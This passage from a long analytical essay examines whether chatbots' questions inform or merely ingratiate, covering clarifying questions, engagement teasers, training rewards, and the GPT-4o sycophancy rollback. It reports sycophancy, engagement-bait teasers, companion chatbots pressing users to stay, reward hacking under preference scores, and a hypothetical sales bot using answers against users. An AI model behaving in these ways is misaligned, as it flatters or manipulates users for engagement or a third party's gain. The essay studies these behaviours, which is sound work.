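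A teaser such as "There is one more thing you should know. Shall I tell you?" does much worse by this measure, because nearly everyone will say yes and the model learns almost nothing from the reply. De Freitas and colleagues coded conversations in which people kept writing after Jessie's "one more thing", and every one of those people showed curiosity. If the extra fact is useful, the model should state it without asking. OpenAI's examples put "If you want…" in the same category as "You'll never believe…", but "If you want…" can introduce a useful offer. A developer who suppressed both equally would lose some of those offers along with the teasers.

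To extend their view to clarifying questions, critics would need to show that models ask them even when no information is missing. In Su and Cardie's tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. This hints at such behaviour, but a model that is bad at recognising ambiguity would do the same.

### Annoyed users and commercial motives

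Many users dislike the hooks, which counts against the idea that such lines are there to please. MediaCat UK reported that some ChatGPT users found that the information a teaser promised didn't exist or never came. Within two days of the first post about the hooks, people had added several guides to stopping them.

Model questions could still be ingratiating even if users dislike them. Huang and colleagues warn that liking may fall when someone asks too many questions, and the frequent askers in their study asked only about ten in fifteen minutes. A user might enjoy the first closing question and be tired of them after a month. People who compared replies during training may also have liked such questions, and the model may have kept asking them in a product whose users did not. If training did reward questions in this way, that would explain why the model asks them, and they would count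 as ingratiating even though they now fail to please.

Critics also point to the companies' commercial interests. Shroff writes that OpenAI and its competitors have "plenty to gain from keeping users hooked", and De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. They see support for a commercial explanation in the contrast with Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. But Flourish is a single app, and its focus on wellness could also explain its behaviour. Chai carried advertisements yet had the lowest rate of the other five. Users also create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a character written as a possessive lover may grab the user's arm because that fits the role.

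The case against OpenAI is no stronger. MediaCat UK noticed that the teasers had become more common around the release of GPT-5.4, and suggested that the new model's ability to handle long conversations might be one reason. Yet OpenAI announced its correction for GPT-5.3 Instant, and it had advertised GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing "less back and forth". MediaCat UK also acknowledged that the teasers might have emerged without OpenAI introducing them.

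OpenAI's decision to cut the teasers is equally hard to interpret. In the companion experiments, "one more thing" kept people talking longest and did not make readers more inclined to leave the app, so a company that cared only about usage seemingly had reason to keep such lines. But those readers saw the line once, while regular ChatGPT users could see a new teaser at the end of many answers in a row. OpenAI may have removed the teasers for its users' sake, or because it feared that annoyed customers would leave.

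## The view that a question can help even when its answer is not needed

On the third view, a question can help the person who reads it, whatever the asker does with the answer. Someone who asks a friend "Which would you regret more, going or staying?" may have no advice to give, but the friend may still come away clearer about whether to take a job abroad. Critics who find that a model has no use for an answer tend to conclude that the question was there to please the user or keep them talking, but on this view that conclusion doesn't follow.

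The formula for value of information leaves such effects out, since it credits a question only with the improvement it brings to the next reply. A fuller account adds the good that the question does the user directly, $D(q)$, and subtracts the effort and delay it causes, $c(q)$:

$$\text{Net benefit}(q) = \text{VoI}(q) + D(q) - c(q).$$

The question about regret could be worth asking even if its value of information were zero. However, $D(q)$ is easy to assert and hard to measure. If pleasure at the asker's interest counted towards it, "Are you looking forward to the trip?" would also count as somewhat helpful, so proponents of this view have to identify a more specific benefit.

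### Checking that the model has understood

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that people in conversation look for positive evidence that the other person has understood, such as a nod or a fitting reply, rather than assuming it unless told otherwise. They do this until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded conversation, a speaker mentions a "young gentleman" from the park and the listener asks "Joe Wright you mean?" The listener has guessed right, so the answer hardly changes what he says next. But by asking, he shows the speaker whom he has in mind, and the speaker could have corrected him if he had been wrong.

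A chatbot that asks "Springfield, Illinois?" can reassure a user in the same way. In the earlier example with odds of 0.95 to 0.05, the answer was worth 0.05 and asking deducted 0.1, so the reassurance would have to be worth more than 0.05 to justify the question. It probably often won't be, because Clark and Brennan themselves hold that people try to keep their joint effort low, that every extra turn adds to it, and that acknowledgements take more effort in typed conversation than in speech. A model can usually give the same evidence by beginning its answer "Trains to Springfield, Illinois, leave at…". Asking first makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, for instance before the model deletes a folder or sends a payment.

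### How often models ask questions that invite thought

Other questions are meant to make the user think. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) counted such questions in four public collections of conversations. They call a question curiosity-oriented if it invites the user to examine evidence, assumptions, explanations or alternatives, as in "Why did this happen?" or "What assumptions are you making?"

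Their non-curious questions keep the task or the conversation going. Some ask for missing context ("What topic should this be about?"), resolve an ambiguity ("What do you mean by X?") or settle a format. Others, which they call engagement maintenance, invite the user to continue ("Would you like me to continue?"). A small problematic group consists of questions that pry into private matters or push the user towards an answer, such as "Isn't this clearly best?" Under this scheme, "Which Springfield?" is non-curious even though it resolves an ambiguity, so a low share of curious questions doesn't mean the rest serve no purpose.

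Software rules first picked out anything that looked like a question. GPT-5 mini then discarded false matches, such as quiz items and lines of fictional dialogue, and classified the rest. In 92% of the cases they checked, human annotators agreed with GPT-5 mini about whether a question expressed curiosity.

| Collection | Questions put to the user | Curious questions | Share of everything the rules picked out | Share of questions put to the user |
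|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 26% | 39% |
| OASST1 | 3,116 | 876 | 24% | 28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 159,918 | 33,938 | 17% | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 22% | 29% |

Borah and colleagues report that 17% to 28% of all questions were curious overall. The low end counts false hits in the total. Without them, the share was between a fifth and two-fifths. Curious questions were most common after messages that argued a point or concerned research, where there is plenty to explore. In WildChat, engagement-maintenance questions and requests for context were among the largest non-curious categories, which gives the critics some support.

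The collections contain replies from older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and human contributors wrote the assistant's replies in OASST1, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models ask such questions. The rate also depends heavily on instructions. In a small trial, Borah and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 80 messages that seemed to call for a question. It asked a curious question in 1% of replies when told to answer directly, and in 52.5% when told to ask if needed.

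### What users wrote next

If curious questions make people think, their next messages should show it. Borah and colleagues paired each curious question with a non-curious one from the same family of models, on the same broad topic and at a similar point in a similar conversation. GPT-5 mini then judged whether the user's next message expressed curiosity. It classified more messages as curious after curious questions, by 12 percentage points in WildChat, 10 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 14 in ShareGPT. The difference in OASST1 was only 1.5 points and could easily have been due to chance. In the first three collections, users also wrote 3 to 11 more words after a curious question, but they did not consistently ask more questions.

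These results are associations. Even after the matching, users who received curious questions had already shown more signs of reasoning in their previous message, and the largest differences appeared among the users who had shown the most. People who are thinking hard may prompt a model to ask curious questions and then just keep thinking hard. Curious questions such as "Why did this happen?" also call for longer answers than questions such as "Do you want bullets or a table?"

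A separate analysis followed users over five later messages. At every point, the difference in curiosity between users who had received curious questions and the others was small enough to be due to chance. Those who had received them showed slightly less curiosity in the first three messages and slightly more in the fifth, which Borah and colleagues see as a possible delayed effect.

### Whether people want such questions

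Borah and colleagues also showed 50 people in the United States messages from users, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, a non-curious question and a curious question. In one message, a user feared regretting a career change. The direct answer was to compare finances, interests and skills. The curious question was what would be hardest to give up about the current job and what a new career might make possible.

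Participants mostly preferred the direct answers and found them more natural, but they more often picked the curious question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking or talking about the topic. They were most open to questions when the user faced a dilemma or was doing creative work or research, and less open when the user wanted an explanation. The researchers counted a curious question as useful if most raters found that it aroused curiosity, was acceptable to ask and was no burden. By that standard, 18 questions were useful, 39 were not, and 36 had ratings too mixed to classify.

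Participants preferred direct answers even though the researchers had looked for messages where a question seemed promising. But the direct answer was always the first option, and participants had to choose between an answer and a question, whereas a model can give both in one reply. They were also reading other people's conversations. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, readers of a transcript were indifferent to questions that the people in the conversation had liked.

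A question may help people even if they dislike it. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) studied AI advice on whether claims are true. Participants especially disliked advice that asked them questions, but they spent the longest on claims that came with such advice, which the researchers treat as a sign of effort. Advice that laid out the reasoning behind a claim was also particularly effective at starting critical thinking, so a model may not need to ask a question to do this.

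*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared two chatbots for instructors who wanted to improve their teaching. The instructors sent a median of ten messages to the one that taught by asking questions and four to the one that mostly explained, but they showed no overall preference. The chatbot an instructor preferred and the one they said taught them more were the same in only 39% of cases. This weakens the case for using preference as a measure of benefit, though instructors' impressions of having learned something don't measure learning either.

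Reflection may also need feedback to be useful. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students rated a practice activity 1.29 points more valuable when they reflected on particular things they had said and received AI feedback on them than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback. Reflecting on particular remarks without feedback did not meaningfully improve the ratings. A model that only asks "What do you think you could have done better?" may therefore achieve little.

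### Acknowledging distress

Questions are also used in emotional support, where *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) defines them as a way to help people articulate their problems. According to *EmoDynamiX* (2024), open questions encourage self-exploration and build rapport. The same question can therefore help the user and improve the asker's standing. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) summarises a scheme by Svikhnushina and colleagues that labels what a question does separately from the intent behind it. For instance, a request for information might express concern or pass judgement.

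In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had 19 people use a companion chatbot for two weeks, in 1,093 sessions. Participants said they felt understood when it explored their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings, which supports the idea that exploratory questions help. But how understood they felt had little to do with how accurately the chatbot estimated their emotions, so the feeling is poor evidence that a model has understood someone.

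A model can also seem caring without asking anything. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared replies by people and by three older models to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters found the models' replies more empathic, averaging 4.14 to 4.20 against 3.71 for the human replies. Only 1% to 11% of each model's replies contained a question, while nearly all restated what the person had said and at least 90% reassured them that their feelings were valid. The raters were onlookers who saw a single reply, though, and a question may be worth more to the person in distress, who can answer it.

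Warmth of this kind can look like an attempt to please. FIGS, the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, helps separate the two by giving each conversation two scores. One measures whether the model yields to the user without good reason, for instance by changing its judgement because the user insists. The other measures whether it acknowledges what the user has shared without exaggerating it or overriding the user's choices. In each of 500 scenarios, a simulated user presses the model over five messages.

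With an ordinary prompt, the eight models tested yielded or flattered in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test this. Seven of them failed to acknowledge the user properly in at most 5.5% of the scenarios that tested acknowledgment. When instructed to put accuracy first, all eight yielded less but acknowledged the user less well. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of yielding or flattering fell from 64% to 7%, while its rate of failing to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth cut the first rate to 25% without raising the second, so making a model less sycophantic need not make it much colder.

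Pulipaka and colleagues also had a model write 50 pairs of replies that shared a warm opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair reached the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless. ELEPHANT, an older benchmark that treats emotional validation as a form of sycophancy, flagged all the sound replies and 96% of the endorsements for validation. The FIGS judge flagged none of the sound replies and 96% of the endorsements. Warmth alone is therefore not evidence of sycophancy. FIGS doesn't score questions separately, but by analogy, kindness alone doesn't make a question ingratiating.

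### Who benefits

Almost any friendly question may please the user, so anyone who holds this view needs a way to tell questions that help the user from those that only make the user think better of the model. One test is whether the question would still help if the user thought no better of the model for asking it. "Which would you regret more?" passes because it could help someone decide even if they read it on a printed worksheet. A user who only wants a train time would get no such help from "Are you looking forward to the trip?"

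The test is about a question's effects, but whether a question is ingratiating depends on why the model asks it. A model might ask "Which would you regret more?" only because users tend to like such questions. The question would be ingratiating but would still help the user.

Suppose a user writes that their father died on Sunday and they can't sleep. If the model asks "Would you like to tell me about him?", the answer won't improve its advice on sleep, but the question gives the user a chance to talk, which may matter more to them than the advice. They can benefit from this without thinking well of the model, though they would lose most of the benefit if the model ignored what they said and went on to list sleep tips.

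If the same user had asked how to close their father's bank account, a sentence of condolence followed by the steps would acknowledge the death without drawing them into a conversation about it. A reply in one of the FIGS tests lacked any such acknowledgement. A user whose fiancée's father had died suddenly described finding the father's affectionate emails to someone else, and a model instructed to be cold replied with orders such as "Delete nothing, block nobody". The judge failed the reply for ignoring the user's grief and shock. A brief acknowledgement could have fixed this without a question.

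A student asks why 0.3 × 0.2 isn't 0.6. The model could answer directly, but instead asks "Should a fifth of 0.3 be larger or smaller than 0.3?" Working that out shows the student that 0.6 is impossible, even if the model never receives the reply. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), participants asked for this kind of step-by-step guidance, and one wanted the option to see the answer, "but not from the beginning". A student with ten minutes left before a deadline may want the answer at once, and the model should then give it. Asking "What do you enjoy most about maths?" would not help the student unless the model used the reply to choose its examples.

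The third user attaches a finished report and asks for a PDF. "Is this for something exciting?" is only friendly. "You'd like a PDF, then?" asks the user to confirm what they just said, which is unnecessary because the conversion leaves the original intact. "Should the comments appear in the PDF?" is an ordinary clarifying question, because the answer changes the file. "What do you hope readers will take away from it?" might have helped the user a week earlier, when the report was still a draft, but now it only delays the file.

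## Whether training rewards questions for pleasing rather than informing

Whether a question is ingratiating depends on why the model asks it, and the obvious place to look for the reason is training. At least three things in training could have led models to often ask "Are you looking forward to the trip?"

A model may ask friendly questions simply because its training text contains them. It first learns to predict huge amounts of human text, and developers usually then train it on examples of good replies. Shop assistants and receptionists often finish with a question, so a model that imitates them will too. If imitation is the whole explanation, friendly questions should appear before anyone has rated a reply and should change little when developers change what raters reward. Such questions may please users, but they aren't ingratiating in the sense used here, because the model would copy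 an unpopular closing line just as readily.

Preference training may also have strengthened friendly questions because raters liked them. If so, these questions would be ingratiating, and they should become more common during preference training whether or not the user has left anything out.

Finally, a developer may reward replies that keep users talking. That should favour any line that is hard to leave unanswered, including teasers and lines that annoy people. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues showed that such lines can keep users talking without pleasing them.

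These explanations can both be true. Preference training mostly strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so a model may learn to ask friendly questions by copying, and ratings may then make those questions common.

### What a rater of a single reply can see

In ordinary preference training, raters don't see what happens after the replies they compare. The middle column below shows illustrative scores from such a rater for the train example, where the two Springfields have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The needed question scores badly because it doesn't give a time yet. The guess with a friendly question scores best because it gives a time and sounds warm.

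| Reply | Score from this reply alone | Score from the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier town | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Which Springfield?" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Guess, then "Are you looking forward to the trip?" | 0.65 | 0.6 at most |

Training on the middle column would make the friendly question more common and the needed one rarer. A rater who saw the whole conversation would rank the needed question higher, even with the usual deduction of 0.1, because the user would name the town and get the right time. The friendly question doesn't help a user who has gone to the station at the wrong time.

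Training can magnify the friendly question's small advantage of 0.05. Some methods have the model write several drafts of a reply and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a quarter of the model's drafts end with the friendly question and the drafts would otherwise score the same. If the method keeps the best of four, the kept draft contains the friendly question whenever at least one of the four does, which happens with probability $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$. One round of selection therefore raises the question's frequency from 25% of all drafts to 68% of those kept.

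Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggested that models guess so often because raters judge single replies. They proposed that raters should answer the model's question, read its next reply, and only then judge whether they got what they wanted. If a direct answer satisfies as many people as a question does, the direct answer ranks higher, so a guess on its own would beat a question followed by the same guess.

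They tested the idea with simulated raters and three small models they had trained to ask a question before every answer. The table shows how closely the models' final answers matched the ones the simulated users wanted, out of 100. The middle column comes from a scoring model trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies by various language models.

| Model | Trained on examples only | Further training on single-reply scores | Further training on the next reply |
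|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Single-reply scores were evidently poor at picking out the most useful of several questions. But the experiment did not compare questions with guesses, so the claim that raters of single replies prefer guesses remains a conjecture. The simulated users also knew the answer they were supposed to want. Zhang and colleagues removed responses that contained it, but hints could remain, which may be partly why asking helped even when a question had only one correct answer. Real users who ask for a fact usually can't give such hints because they don't know the answer.

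In another version, the models could choose between asking and answering. After training on examples alone, they asked in 12% to 43% of cases, so imitation can teach a model to ask. Preference training based on the next reply raised this to 56% to 61%, but had less effect on their judgement of when to ask. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from asking at random at the same rate.

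### Rewards for interaction and rewards for information

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each possible reply, their method simulates the next few turns with another model playing the user, and then scores the resulting conversation $t$ against the user's goal $g$:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx R_{\text{ext}}(t,g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t).$$

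The first term measures success at the task, such as whether the finished program works. The second penalises length, and the third is a judge model's score for qualities such as interactivity. The judge's instructions reserve the top interactivity score for an assistant that is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions". If the judge considers a question relevant, asking it can therefore raise the reward twice, once by improving the result and once regardless of the result.

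One of their examples closely resembles the train case. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave a function with several steps the user hadn't requested, and another asked about the user's preferences first. A judge rating helpfulness from the reply alone preferred the first, although its function was wrong. The second scored much higher when the score was based on simulated future turns.

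The trained model solved 16.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the same base model with a prompt encouraging questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, compared with the unprompted base model. Many of its questions must therefore have been useful, or at least not a waste of time.

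Training also made the model ask more needless questions. On a separate test, the share of ambiguous questions that it asked about rose from 16% to 53%, but the share of clear questions that it asked about also rose, from 10% to 28%. One participant in the writing study complained that it requested information they had already given. The interactivity score may have caused the needless questions, or the model may have been bad at recognising ambiguity. Wu and colleagues compared rewards that covered different lengths of future conversation, but they didn't test the long-range reward without its interactivity score, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

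Several projects in 2026 rewarded models for asking about missing information. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes details from mathematical and medical questions, lists what was removed, and gives the model credit at each turn for questions that cover an item on the list. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to requests for images. If a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast, a model could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. The second question matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

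The method starts from a detailed description of an image, hides some of the details and rewards the model for the share of them it recovers. The simulated user knows the full description but reveals only what the model asks about, and some simulated users lose patience. Asking whether the user enjoys breakfast would earn no reward and use up one of a limited number of questions. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

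Such a score doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so it can't favour a question for being pleasing, but it can still lead a model to ask too few or too many questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to work out which of several candidates a speaker meant. In one run with a common reinforcement-learning method (training by trial and error for a reward), the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that called for two or three. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that training on tasks that needed questions led the model to ask unnecessary ones elsewhere, though penalties reduced them. A model can therefore learn to ask unnecessary questions from a reward for useful ones, even if no one liked the unnecessary ones.

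### What raters seem to like

There is little direct evidence that raters prefer replies with friendly questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a suggestive example from counselling. A man said his wife had made him smile that day because they had gone for ice cream after her dentist's appointment. A model trained only on a preference score praised how he had "framed it" and asked what his wife was like "on that first date", though he had not mentioned a first date. It then asked whether he would rather discuss something else. A model whose training also penalised bad habits asked one question, about whether the place was special or the outing spontaneous.

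The first reply offers praise, asks two questions and shows little sign of attention to what the man had written, as critics would expect if training rewarded pleasing the user. But this is a single example, and the better reply also ends with a friendly question. In counselling, either closing question might help the man to talk.

Respondents in the survey by Borah and colleagues preferred direct answers, which is some evidence against the idea that training rewards questions for pleasing. But they did not rate an answer followed by a friendly question, the combination that scored 0.65 in the train example.

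In the comparable case of sycophancy, a popular explanation is that models flatter because raters reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by grading how far each reply agreed with the user in three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, where paid crowdworkers chose between replies, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew on people in five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right, so the model ought to have agreed.

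Raters' preference for agreement is therefore weaker and less consistent than the popular explanation requires. They could respond differently to questions. On the scale that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, a clarifying question in response to a user's claim counts as less agreeable than a neutral reply, because it withholds agreement the user may want. A friendly question about a train journey withholds no agreement, so we can infer little from these results about how raters would judge it.

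Developers can also have a model do the rating, in which case its instructions can strongly affect what training rewards. The same researchers looked for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge model favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasised or suppressed 20 of these values. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Telling a judge to value "showing interest in the user" might similarly make it favour friendly questions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

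### Feedback from the person who was asked

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, people liked partners who asked them many questions, but people who only read the transcripts did not. Paid raters are often in the readers' position, judging conversations they did not take part in, while a thumbs-up in a chatbot app comes from the person the model asked. If people respond to chatbots as they do to human partners, user feedback should favor pleasing questions more strongly than paid ratings do. This is an inference from conversations between people, and no study appears to have compared the two kinds of feedback on the same questions.

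The preference collections give mixed support to the idea that people favour agreement more when they wrote the message. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests. Overall, the voters did not favour agreement more than the crowdworkers did. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or personal relations, though, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. People may be easier to please when they are wrong themselves. But the two collections also contain different models and messages, either of which could explain the contrast.

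*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a much better test. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to the prediction. Training also rewarded all three for helpfulness, as judged by paid annotators, and for safety. Each version then answered at least a million messages from real users.

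| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Training for hearts made the chatbot more pleasing. Its tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Yet both versions trained for hearts ended their replies with about half as many questions, such as "How can I help you further?" Reply length changed by no more than 2%, so shorter replies can't explain the drop.

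The likely reason is that people often use a heart to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. In one example, the heart-predicting model scored two replies to a greeting, and "It was nice chatting with you", followed by good wishes for the day, scored higher than a reply that asked how the user was.

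This result counts against the simple form of the inference. The feedback came from the chatbot's own users, and training on it made closing questions less common. The version not trained on hearts asked about twice as many, so those questions must have come from somewhere else, such as copied text or the annotators' idea of helpfulness. But hearts are an unusual signal because they carry a sense of farewell. A thumbs-up may not, and a reward for continuing the conversation carries the opposite sense.

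Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used that reward for the companion app Chai. In its simplest form, their method counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message. They trained a small model to predict this and used it to select the best of four replies from the chatbot. A complete answer to a question about train times would score badly, because a user who knows the time may not need to reply. Adding "Are you looking forward to the trip?" would give the user a reason to reply.

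The method made conversations up to 70% longer. In a separate thirty-day trial, the researchers tested three targets for the predicting model, comparing each with the chatbot without a predicting model.

| What the model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
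| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In Irvine and colleagues' study, the replies that kept people talking were not the ones that did most to bring them back, so a developer who wants users to return has some reason not to reward conversation length alone. The researchers did not measure how often the chatbot asked questions. Their results therefore show that companies can successfully train for engagement, but not whether this chatbot became more engaging by asking more questions.

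A survey chatbot provides more direct evidence of which questions such training favours. *AURA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to choose between types of follow-up. In one configuration, requests for specific examples fell from 58.5% to 22.2% of follow-ups. Across configurations, invitations to elaborate rose from 27.4% to around half, and bare prompts to continue rose from almost none to between 6% and 10%. The chatbot also acknowledged people's answers more often. Requests for examples had been putting respondents off, so the chatbot learned to ask less demanding questions. The change may also have helped the survey, since the researchers concluded that invitations to elaborate brought better answers than repeated requests for new examples.

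### The GPT-4o update and written rules

The best-known case of training that rewarded pleasing users is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the update made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Three days later, the company began to withdraw it because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

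OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

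Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and it released the model. A model that asked too many friendly questions could pass the same process just as easily, particularly if users enjoyed the questions during the few days of the trial.

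The episode is evidence that live ratings can help reward a model for pleasing people. It is only indirect evidence about questions, because OpenAI didn't mention them in its explanation. A "more proactive" model might well ask more questions, but it might also make more suggestions. OpenAI also combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show what the thumbs ratings would have done by themselves.

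The April update also shows that a written rule affects a model only as far as the rewards and examples enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company trained the update. Compliance with the Model Spec is one of the things OpenAI considers when it chooses rewards, but a different reward encouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI has since extended the document, adding a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025 and one called "Respect real-world ties" in October. The second discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Rules against flattery and dependence apply well to a companion that begs its user to stay. They apply much less to a question like "Are you looking forward to the trip?", which praises nobody and is unlikely to isolate anyone. A rule that covered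 this question would have to address what the answer is for.

### A study that could isolate the cause

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of training on ingratiating questions. The study by Han and colleagues comes closest in design, since its three chatbots differed only in the weight given to heart reactions in training. But Han and colleagues counted all closing questions together, without checking whether the answers would have changed what the chatbot did.

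To study the cause, researchers could start with a model trained only on text and example replies. They would count how often it asks needed questions and how often it asks friendly ones, both when a request lacks an important detail and when it is complete. They would then train a second copy on the same examples with the friendly closing questions deleted. If those questions largely disappeared from the second copy's replies, copying from the examples would explain most of them at this stage.

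Next, the researchers would train the first model further in four ways, using the same requests each time. In one, outsiders would rate single replies. In another, the people who had sent the requests would rate single replies. In a third, those people would rate at the end of the conversation whether they had got what they needed. In the fourth, the researchers would reward the model whenever the user sent another message.

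Raters would need to compare carefully matched replies. For the train request, they might see the question "Which Springfield?" and three versions of the same guess, one on its own, one followed by "Are you looking forward to the trip?", and one followed by "Enjoy the trip!" The last version is included because a rater may like the friendly question only for its warmth. If both warm endings became equally common, training would have rewarded friendliness in general.

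If friendly questions are mainly a habit, they should stay about as common under any of the four rewards. If models ask them because raters like them, they should become more common when people rate single replies, and more common still when the raters are the people who were asked the questions, if the inference from Huang and colleagues holds. A reward for further messages should also favour friendly questions, along with teasers that users dislike. Ratings at the end of the conversation should instead favour clarifying questions such as "Which Springfield?"

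An increase in friendly questions wouldn't by itself prove that raters' goodwill caused it, because raters might also find those questions useful. The researchers could ask raters separately how much they liked the model and how useful they found the reply, then repeat the training with the effect of liking removed from the scores. If the friendly questions became less common and the needed ones remained, the model would have been asking the friendly ones because they made raters like it.

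## Whether questions make people trust, disclose and agree

People who enjoy a chatbot's questions may also come to trust it, confide in it or adopt its opinions. If so, ingratiating questions that only waste a few seconds in a conversation about trains could do real damage in one about a loan or an election.

### Goodwill and tailoring

Suppose a rail company uses a chatbot to sell first-class tickets. The chatbot might ask "Are you looking forward to the trip?" and ignore the answer, in which case the question could make the traveller easier to persuade only by creating goodwill. It might instead ask "Will you be working on the train?" and use the answer to tailor its argument, recommending first class for its tables to people with work to do and for its wide seats to everyone else.

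The question about work is genuine rather than ingratiating. It passes both checks, because the traveller hasn't said whether they will be working and the answer changes what the chatbot does next. But the chatbot uses the answer for the company's purposes. Suppose half of travellers will be working, and each argument persuades 30% of the people it suits and 10% of the others. Without asking, the chatbot sells upgrades to 20% of travellers, whichever argument it picks. If it asks first, it sells to 30%. At a profit of £15 per upgrade, the answer is worth £1.50 per traveller to the company. If the upgrade costs £20 but is worth only £10 to the people who buy it, each sale leaves a traveller £10 worse off, and the question costs travellers an average of £1 each.

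An answer can't do this harm when a model chooses its reply for the user's benefit and judges the odds correctly, because the model could always ignore the answer and reply as it would have done anyway. The harm becomes possible when the model chooses the reply $r_V$ that best serves someone else's goal $V$. The question then changes the user's position by

$$\Delta_U(q) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[U(r_V(a))\mid a\big]\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[U(r_V)\big],$$

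where $r_V(a)$ is the reply that best serves $V$ once the model knows the answer $a$. In the rail example, travellers lose an average of £3 if the chatbot asks and £2 if it doesn't, so $\Delta_U$ is −£1. A question can therefore be a sincere request for information and still harm the person who answers it. Tailoring can also do good. A nurse who asks what worries a patient about a vaccine, and then addresses that worry, is doing much the same as the rail chatbot.

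### Expressed interest between people

*Tell me more*, a 2010 paper by Chen, Minson and Tormala whose abstract appears in the blog post *How To Easily Be More Likable And Make People More Receptive* (2011), studied a form of the goodwill route using elaboration questions, which ask people to say more about their views and the reasons for them. In the second study, participants listened to a speaker who argued against their opinion. Preparing elaboration questions for the speaker made them more open to a conversation. They also thought better of people who typically hold the speaker's view and judged the speaker's conclusions more valid.

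In that study, though, the people who became more receptive were the ones preparing the questions. When a chatbot asks "Why do you think so?", the user is answering a question, not preparing one. If the result carries over to chatbots, they might win more agreement by inviting users' questions than by asking their own.

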